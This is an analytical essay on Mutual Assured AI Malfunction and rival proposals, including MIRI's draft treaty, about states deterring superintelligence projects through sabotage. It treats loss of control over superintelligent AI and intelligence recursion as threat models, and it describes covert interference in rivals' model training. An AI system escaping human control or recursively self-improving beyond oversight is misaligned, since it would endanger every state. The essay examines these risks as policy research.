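# Treating a rival's AI project as a sabotage target because of its capability

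## What the proposals are and what they count as hostile

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

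Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state with sole control of such a system could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. They therefore expect rivals to try to stop any project that comes close, which they call a "destabilizing" AI project. Sabotage might begin with covert interference in a model's training and move up an escalation ladder (an ordered list of hostile steps) to physical attacks on data centres. The strategy's other two parts are keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands and staying competitive in AI, but most of the argument since has been about the sabotage.

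States ordinarily threaten force in response to an attack, or to one they see coming. Under MAIM, a state could sabotage a rival's AI project even if the rival had not attacked anyone, broken a treaty or announced a hostile plan. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that states would disrupt a superintelligence project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat, and that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Each state would therefore decide for itself whether a rival's project was a threat. There is little precedent between great powers for using force on this basis. American officials considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union while it was developing its first nuclear weapons, but settled on deterrence instead.

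MAIM is partly a forecast that powerful states will threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects, whether or not anyone advises it, and partly a recommendation to make those threats orderly, with known warnings and limits. The forecast has some support from people with other aims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a world of mutual sabotage threats as a possible default. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI agrees that states will act if a rival develops AI without restriction, but doubts that MAIM would be effective or stable.

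### Four grounds for calling a project hostile

A government that wants to justify sabotage has to explain why the rival's project is a proper target. It could point to an attack the owner has already made, signs that the owner intends one, the breach of an agreed limit, or a capability the project has reached or is racing toward. People in this debate disagree mainly about which of these reasons they would accept.

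An attack is the least disputed reason to treat a rival as hostile, and two proposals from RAND, an American policy research organisation, stay close to that standard. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States and China formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would protect its own systems and society and keep the means to retaliate, so that neither could expect to get away with an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to become more resilient and to prepare for aggression that uses AI. Their strategy does not try to slow anyone's progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match humans across most cognitive work). Under either proposal, building a very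 powerful system would not in itself make a rival a target.

The traditional ground for striking first is a rival's intent to attack, shown by signs such as troops massing at a border or orders going out. None of the main AI proposals rests on intent alone, though Hendrycks and Khoja do use the language of intent. They write that the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that a rival which hardened its project against sabotage and refused all demands for transparency would have confirmed its belligerence. But they also hold that promises of peaceful use would not resolve the problem, since Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise. If even a sincere promise cannot clear a project, then the argument depends mostly on the project's power and little on its owner's intentions.

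Some proposals would use force against a breach of an agreed limit, much as a state enforces a law. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's researchers have continued to favour such an international agreement. But Yudkowsky meant the airstrikes to reach countries outside the agreement as well, and a state that never signed has broken no promise. For that state, the limit works much like a rule about capability, except that more governments back it and the state knows of it beforehand.

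MAIM treats a rival's AI project as a target for sabotage because of its capability. The example its defenders give most often is an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people, and regard it as the most plausible path to AI dominance. They worry about a decisive strategic advantage (a "strategic monopoly" in the MAIM paper), a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also favours this kind of deterrence over a race, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew so secure that only missile strikes could stop them.

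A capability trigger also covers projects whose owners mean no harm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could undermine its rivals' security, while a state that loses control could undermine everyone's. Good intentions would not prevent the harm in the second case, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even allies would be gravely concerned. Calling such a project "hostile" strains the word, because it then describes the danger to others rather than the owner's purpose. This makes sabotage harder to justify under rules written for aggressors.

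The grounds for sabotage can also blur together over time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats based on capability will push states into inspections and then into enforceable agreements. A breach of those agreements could then become the trigger. Abecassis would instead set the line earlier, at precursors to capability such as the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Such a line would count as an agreed limit only if the rival had agreed to it.

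Before MAIM was proposed, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose topics include AI policy, described the choice between these positions as the "rival AI deployment problem". The essay considers an actor with highly convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The actor could acquiesce, which avoids a fight but leaves the rival to decide how safely the system is used and for what. It could seek an agreement before deployment on both safety and the purposes the AI would serve, though each side would need some way to check that the other kept to it. Or it could coerce the rival, using measures that range from sanctions through clandestine operations to the threat of military strikes.

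The author thought acquiescence unlikely between major powers and coercion potentially catastrophic, and concluded that agreement might be the least bad option. Today's positions match these three options fairly closely. MAIM is a form of coercion, and MIRI's researchers want an agreement backed by force. Mazarr's plan is nearest to acquiescence but is much more active than the essay's version, since the state that refrains from sabotage also invests in its own AI, watches its rival closely and prepares to withstand an attack. The essay's author also made the large simplifying assumption that each state knows how far along its rival is.

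### How deterrence works

Deterring someone means making an action look worse to them than not taking it. Abecassis uses Taiwan to illustrate the parts of deterrence. The United States, often with its allies, is the deterrer, China is the deterred party, and the unwanted action is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. The start of such an attack is the red line. A red line is a trigger that the deterrer announces to its rival in advance, although Washington leaves this one implicit under a policy of "strategic ambiguity". The threat is possible military intervention together with severe economic harm. Some of the literature calls the deterred party the "aggressor" and the deterrer the "defender". Using those labels for AI prejudges which side is the aggressor, because the "defender" in MAIM is the side that would strike first. The labels also suggest fixed roles, but under MAIM the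 United States and China would each be trying to deter the other.

Deterrence works by influencing the rival's decision. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from what he called brute force, which removes the rival's ability to act. Under this distinction, threatening to wreck a training run is deterrence, while actually wrecking it is brute force. But sabotage can also deter, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited sabotage to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. Deterrence also depends on how the rival sees its alternatives. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that war with the United States was dangerous, but they chose it because their other options looked worse.

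A state can deter an action in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a state arms a vulnerable ally so that an invader would expect to lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded, as with the threat of economic sanctions after an invasion. Sabotaging the AI project itself is denial, because the rival loses what it was trying to build. Attacks on assets unrelated to AI would be punishment, and these also appear on the upper rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. Strategists often consider denial more reliable, provided the deterrer can carry it out.

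Either kind of threat has to be credible. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign policy think tank, says the rival must see both the capability and the will to carry out the threat. A government may have the missiles but fail to convince anyone that it would risk war by using them. Defense Priorities adds that the threat must come with an implicit assurance that the rival will not suffer if it refrains. Without that assurance, the rival may expect an attack whatever it does and have no reason to hold back.

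Strategists also distinguish two kinds of first strike. A state launches a preemptive attack to forestall an enemy attack that is about to happen. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a power it might use later, and prefers to fight now because it expects to be weaker if it waits. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb.

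The literature on MAIM describes sabotage as both preventive and preemptive. The original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear development. By the usual definitions, sabotaging an AI project because of its capability is preventive unless there is also evidence that the owner is about to use the AI to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that the arrival of superintelligence is itself the attack, or close to it. That is a claim about what a lead in AI does to rivals, and calling the sabotage preemptive does not establish it.

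MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other during the Cold War. Each had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, using weapons such as missile submarines that are hard to find and destroy. If enough weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, neither side gains by striking first or needs to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Fear of destruction also makes leaders wary of smaller wars that could become nuclear. Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts this logic by making first strikes an established practice, when peace under MAD depended on their futility. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ. They call the parallel a teaching device and say the case for MAIM must rest on the particular features of AI.

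### Seven conditions for success

Abecassis drew on this body of theory in April 2025 to write a checklist for any deterrence regime, and in particular on Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2020). Mazarr, who would later propose the no-preemption pledge, had named three things that decide whether deterrence succeeds: how strongly the aggressor wants to act, how clear the defender is about what it forbids and what it will do, and whether the defender has the capability and will to follow through. Abecassis divides these more finely:

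1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability to carry out its threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry it out is credible.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain the rival could hope for.
7. The rival is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

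Conditions 1 and 2 can conflict. A line based on some visible activity may be easy to monitor but leave the rival another route to the same end, and if the line covers exactly what is dangerous, outsiders may be unable to see when it is crossed. Condition 6 depends as much on the rival's estimate of the gain as on the size of the threat, so a penalty that would deter a contented state may not deter a frightened or ambitious one. Condition 7 requires only that leaders give some weight to consequences, not that they be perfectly rational. Abecassis warns that American and Chinese leaders may weigh consequences differently because they differ in perception, culture and tolerance for risk.

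Defense Priorities treats the rival's confidence that restraint will keep it safe as essential, but the list does not include this assurance separately. Abecassis mentions assurances only at the end of the essay, as a subject for further research. The omission matters more for a threat triggered by capability than for one triggered by attack. A state can easily show that it has not attacked anyone, but it may find it much harder to show that a large AI programme with good civilian uses is not on its way to superintelligence.

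## The case for sabotage before any hostile act

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for MAIM by way of a dilemma, which is meant to hold even if a project's owner could prove its good intentions. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A state is close to building superintelligence.
2. It will either keep control of the system or lose control of it.
3. If it loses control, the system could endanger every state.
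4. If it keeps control, it could use the system to dominate its rivals.
5. So the project threatens the rivals' survival, whatever its owner intends.
6. The rivals can disable the project before it succeeds, and would rather take the risks of doing so than wait.
7. So they will threaten to sabotage it, and will carry out the threat if the project continues.

The fear of losing control has to do with how fast AI research might go. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks describes a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly gains 100,000 AI systems that do world-class research at 100 times human speed. A state that began such a process might have superintelligence a year later. He adds that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think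 people might lose control of it.

If the state did keep control, its rivals would worry about what it could invent. Hendrycks gives the example of a missile defence good enough to weaken a rival's secure second strike, though whether a lead in AI would bring that much power is disputed. A promise not to exploit the advantage would be hard to make binding. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether the United States could build the promise into its AI by requiring the system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits.

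*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed announcing the paper, argues that if Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence, the United States would face an existential threat whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. Washington might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, the op-ed argues, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond in the same way to an American project. Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, agrees in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that imminent superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it.

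The dilemma is hard to escape because losing control of a superintelligence and being dominated by whoever controls it call for different remedies. Better safety research would lower the risk of losing control, but rivals would then face a superintelligence that someone else reliably controlled. Sharing the system with rivals would ease their fear of domination but leave the risk of losing control unchanged.

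Even so, a threat to survival leads to sabotage only if step 6 is also true. Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this would require China to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer slower AI development to war with China. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most labs have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take years of effort that a state in a race could hardly spare.

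### What would set off the sabotage

The paper describes the trigger for sabotage in several ways. In the abstract, it is a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which describes the builder's actions and motives. Elsewhere the target is a "destabilizing" project, which describes the project's effect on the balance of power. A builder with modest aims could have that effect without wanting it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that a state can expect to see its project disabled "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

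That last test depends on the rival's belief rather than the builder's conduct. Suppose a country trains a large model for medical research, and a rival's intelligence service wrongly concludes that an intelligence recursion has begun. The project meets the test, even though nobody has made a bid for dominance and the balance of power may be safe. It could also become a target overnight if the rival elected a more fearful government. The word "any" widens the test further, because where several states are capable of sabotage, the most anxious one sets the limit for everyone. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

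The paper tells builders what to expect, and the sentence is hard to fault as a prediction because governments do act on what they believe. It would be a poor standard for deciding when sabotage is justified, because it doesn't allow for a rival's beliefs being wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a firmer standard when they say that disruption would "clearly be warranted" against an intelligence recursion, which a builder can choose not to start.

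Abecassis, writing for MIRI, notes that the paper does not define its red line precisely. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay explains why recursion in particular would count as a bid for dominance. The gap between a state's AI and its rival's endangers the state much more than the absolute level of capability does. If the United States and China stayed close throughout, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. During a recursion, however, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability.

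Some narrower capabilities might also provoke sabotage. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks mentions AI that makes the oceans more transparent, which could let a state find its rival's nuclear submarines. Expert-level skill in virology would probably not provoke sabotage between superpowers, because it mainly helps terrorists and other rogue actors, and great powers share an interest in keeping it from them. The list is open-ended, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity, which they expect talks between states to reduce over time.

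### The escalation ladder

The first step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI projects are doing. States already spy on each other in peacetime, and Hendrycks and Khoja remark that their agencies need little excuse to spy on AI projects too. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a model's training so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

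If quiet methods fail, a state could disrupt the project with overt cyberattacks, which its owner is bound to notice. The next step up is physical attacks on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* observes that the paper carefully presents them as a last resort, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview with Frazier, since a state could achieve the same result with less drastic measures. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI.

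A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably also sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That argument follows from the fear of domination, but theft does nothing about loss of control, because two states would then have the dangerous system.

Ideally, neither side would escalate far. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter a project. If it were not, starting with milder actions would give the builder several chances to stop and would show that the other side was prepared to go further.

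### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default form of this arrangement as "unstructured preemption", in which each state acts on its own fears, and they propose several measures to make it safer.

Nuclear powers learned to map the steps toward a launch so that neither side misread the other. AI powers would likewise tell each other their escalation ladders, meaning what they might do and in what order. A government whose training run came under cyberattack could then recognise a limited warning and would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond to warnings predictably.

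Data centres would go in remote places. Hendrycks borrows the idea from "city avoidance", the Cold War practice of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. An attack on a remote data centre, or on a power plant that served only the data centre, would harm fewer people and give the victim less reason to hit back hard. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical military infrastructure. The measure also makes sabotage less risky for whoever is considering it. This is partly intended, because a threat is more credible when carrying it out would not be a catastrophe.

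States would also agree not to harden their AI projects against attack, even though this would leave valuable assets exposed. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a regime of sabotage threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to disrupt it. A data centre deep underground would be harder to observe and harder to disrupt.

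The same reasoning applies to secrecy. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks says that securing American labs against a superpower's spies would take many years, make the labs less competitive and probably be destabilizing. Yet the non-proliferation part of the strategy includes better information security, to keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. Labs would therefore need enough security to stop a criminal gang, but not so much that China's intelligence services could no longer see what they were doing. It is not obvious that anyone can build such security, particularly if AI tools make criminals better hackers.

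A ban on hardening data centres against attack also widens the grounds for sabotage. According to one reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. A project could then become a target for making itself hard to attack, perhaps long before the facility had trained any AI. Its owner might only be trying to protect it from sabotage.

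Inspections are meant to reduce guesswork. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand them, and point to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. They also imagine AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether a facility was creating dangerous new models, without revealing trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest technology to verify where AI chips are located.

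With inspection, states could spare ordinary consumer services. A data centre that answers the public's questions or helps people write software does not threaten the balance of power, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to be able to tell it apart from one that is running a recursion. Hendrycks expects competition to continue in robotics, chips and drones. The same computers can do both kinds of work, but without some way to distinguish them, a frightened state might attack every large data centre it could reach.

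A state could take some of these steps alone, but others need its rivals to cooperate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty, but that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. So the version most likely to arise on its own is also the one they consider more dangerous.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects, and the conflict they would cause, for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. MAIM does not ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Against racing to AGI*, mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a state in a race tries to slow its opponent and speed itself up.

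Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the economic benefits of less dangerous AI will improve relations between states. States could then begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed way of sharing the benefits. Under this plan, a recursion could be grounds for sabotage if one state ran it alone but acceptable if several states supervised it. The plan resolves both halves of the dilemma if the supervisors can keep the system under control and do not quarrel over who commands it.

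Delaney doubts that the waiting period would be stable without good verification. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break out first. The regime might have to last for years or decades while researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, and a single secret project could end it.

### The answer to critics

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered MAIM's critics in an essay that Khoja suggested might argue for deterrence better than the original paper had. Several critics had compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney, for instance, listed seven features that made mutual assured destruction work, including the ability to identify an attacker and the survival of enough weapons to strike back. They found all seven missing or doubtful for AI.

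Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. To retaliate, a state has to absorb an attack, identify the attacker and have weapons left. Sabotage is aimed at the AI project itself, which the state has already found, and it doesn't require anyone to have attacked first. They call this preemption. A builder that expects someone to wreck a project costing billions has a reason not to begin, even if it would never learn who the saboteur was.

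The reply works for sabotage meant to stop a project, but less well for early, limited sabotage meant as a warning. If a model trains badly, its developers may suspect a bug. Even if they suspect sabotage, they may not know which government objects or what would satisfy it, so a state that wants its warning understood will often have to admit to the sabotage.

The authors themselves sometimes use the language of retaliation. The TIME op-ed says the United States must make clear that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation", and the conclusion of the original paper speaks of a "retaliatory response". A state can only retaliate for something a rival has done, so this language treats building the system as the first hostile act.

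Hendrycks and Khoja come close to saying so outright. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja turn the charge around: the state pursuing total dominance is the one behaving unilaterally and coercively, and its rivals are defending themselves. This is their ground for calling such a pursuit an act of war, and for regarding sabotage as a proportionate response. On this view, sabotage does not come before any hostile act, because the project is one. (Whether the law of self-defence would agree is another matter.)

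This argument covers only half of the original dilemma, because a government that loses control of a system it meant for medicine has not sought dominance. Combining the act-of-war argument with a test based on belief is also risky, because a state could then be guilty of an act of war because its rival misread its intentions.

Other critics warned that MAIM would increase the danger of war. Rehman and colleagues feared premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold pointed to hidden projects and sudden jumps in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would fear a rival close to superintelligence even if nobody had proposed a deterrence regime. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models.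 The two write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate.

That is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a calm world, since a race to superintelligence would not be calm. It is less convincing against other ways of managing the race, because what states fear depends partly on what they have learned to regard as hostile. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But public threats to sabotage AI projects would help cause that change, so MAIM would create some of the resulting tension.

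Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would give a builder any reason to stop. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or rivals wreck it, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Tying the harshest threats to recursion would encourage the state to choose less risky methods, and protecting itself against sabotage would use up money it could have spent on research. They also doubt that a state would press on regardless if it expected so strong a response.

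### Forecast or recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs its forecast with its recommendation, and they think it "genuinely unclear" whether either is right.

There is evidence for both readings. The abstract presents MAIM as a description of the situation AI superpowers are already in, and an appendix denies advocating attacks. But the TIME op-ed says what the United States "must make clear" and calls for more cyberattack capacity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, says in *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* that the paper "is not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

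A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay concedes that "This could have been clearer in the paper" and separates a descriptive claim from a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing power, and have reason to do so if they fear a large gap or a loss of control. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as conditions change, for example if developers come to need less centralised computing or governments protect their projects more heavily.

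This version recommends keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and threatening to sabotage them, but it does not recommend an attack. The distinction is real but hard to maintain, because a threat deters only if the rival believes the state would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem.

Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that in this forecast he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not claim that China was already thinking this way. So the abstract's statement about the present is best read as a claim about what states could do to each other's projects. Whether they will want to depends on how seriously their leaders come to take superintelligence.

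Delaney later quantified the forecast, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader in AI. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the second counts only actual attacks, so the result leaves out cases in which a threat is enough. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down.

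A government cannot decide what to do from such a forecast alone. Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite policy that is consistent with the same forecast: the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. For Delaney, the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept physical attacks on data centres to get one, but a person who expects those attacks to end in nuclear war would put avoiding them first.

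## The case for using force only to uphold an agreed limit

Under MAIM, a government cannot know in advance which of its AI projects a rival will find intolerable. If a treaty set a fixed limit, a project would become a target only by breaking it, and a government that stayed within the limit could expect other states to leave its data centres alone, however nervous they felt.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a blunt early statement of this idea in TIME in 2023, when he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, backed by airstrikes and with no exception for governments or militaries. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too short. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power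 anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would enforce these rules even at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky accepts that risk because he expects superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, to kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. Critics who put the chance of catastrophe below 20% called the plan insane and said bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Some of his defenders thought the policy could make sense even if the chance were 10 or 20%. The answer also depends on how much the threat of airstrikes raises the chance of nuclear war.

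### Drawing the line early

Researchers at MIRI have since tried to specify where the limit should lie. David Abecassis, in an essay that MIRI published as the author's own view, argues that a threat against intelligence recursion comes "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A company could move the same AI systems from ordinary programming to AI research, which would leave rivals very little time to notice and respond. A state could also use what strategists call "salami slicing", automating slightly more of its research each month so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

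This is why Abecassis prefers to set the limit earlier, at chip fabrication or concentrated computing power. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a supply chain with few producers, so other states can count them well before the dangerous system exists. The drawback is that everyone waits longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers proposed specific limits in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost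 about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, so an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. Doing it faster would require a larger unmonitored cluster, which would itself break the treaty.

The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would make a model dangerous, and they think guessing too high would be much worse than guessing too low. People could keep using existing models, but the authors warn that if one of those models could already do much of the work of AI research, states would have to control its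 use as well as training.

Better algorithms also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years a developer would need only about an eightieth as much, so a run of little more than 10^22 FLOP could match one that used to take 10^24. The draft therefore bans research into better algorithms too. But a few people with ordinary computers could break that ban, and other governments would have to rely on interviews, informants and spies to find out. The treaty loses much of its advantage over MAIM when it covers research, because research can't be counted the way computation can.

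### How the draft treaty would use force

Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. A member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Except in an emergency, it would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

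The attacking state would not have to prove what the project was for, because under Article II members assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. A group of hospitals that used too much computation on a harmless medical model would be in the same legal position as a secret weapons laboratory. This rule is crude, but the hospitals could have stayed safe by counting their operations and keeping within the limits, which would not protect them under MAIM.

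The draft is weaker on who decides that a breach has happened. A member accused of one has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can then impose remedies or recommend force. The Council acts by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Article XII requires the Council to review an attack but does not require its permission for one. In a crisis between the two countries, each government would still judge the evidence for itself, much as it would under MAIM, though both would be judging it against the same numerical limit. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The promise not to retaliate looks especially fragile, since it would have to hold after American missiles had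 hit a Chinese data centre, or Chinese missiles an American one.

*On the rationality of deterring ASI*, the executive summary of the MAIM proposal, argues that voluntary industry pauses cannot change the fact that governments see AI as a route to military dominance. This is a fair objection to a treaty that nobody enforces, but the MIRI draft provides for both inspections and force. The two camps differ more over which should come first. Hendrycks and colleagues would start with the threat of force and use it to obtain inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot base a threat on a limit it cannot monitor, and it would need the inspections to monitor it. The state could threaten something easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail. A treaty avoids this circularity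 only if both sides sign willingly, and the MIRI draft admits that the political will does not yet exist.

MIRI's researchers have also considered whether threats could lead to a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their research agenda of May 2025, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the risk of war under this regime as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and rate both as low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the comparison favours the halt because it assumes that states have already agreed to one. The researchers see it as an advantage of sabotage threats that they need much less cooperation. They ask what might turn such a standoff into a verified agreement, and suggest credible promises of non-aggression or a way to share AI's benefits.

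### States that never signed

Like the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed, the draft's Protective Actions could be used against countries outside the agreement. A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. The rules are harsher for non-members. A member may run a big data centre under supervision, while a non-member may not own or operate any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

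Members that attacked an outsider's project would be using force because of what its computers might produce, as under MAIM. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use force only against states that break an agreement. The draft calls such a project a "violation", but a treaty does not normally bind a state that has refused to join it.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not close this gap. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions rather than authorising airstrikes. Iraq was bombed in 1998 for obstructing weapons inspectors, but it was under an inspection regime that followed its defeat in the Gulf War. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. No treaty in these cases authorised its members to bomb a country that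 had never joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such clause, and India, Israel and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons outside it. MIRI's researchers reply that the world could live with a few more nuclear powers but might not survive a single superintelligence.

Supporters can also say that outsiders would have fair warning and would see the United States and China accept the same cap on training, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The shared cap should ease the suspicion that the rule exists to keep the leaders ahead, although the same two countries would run the Council and could block any change to the AI treaty.

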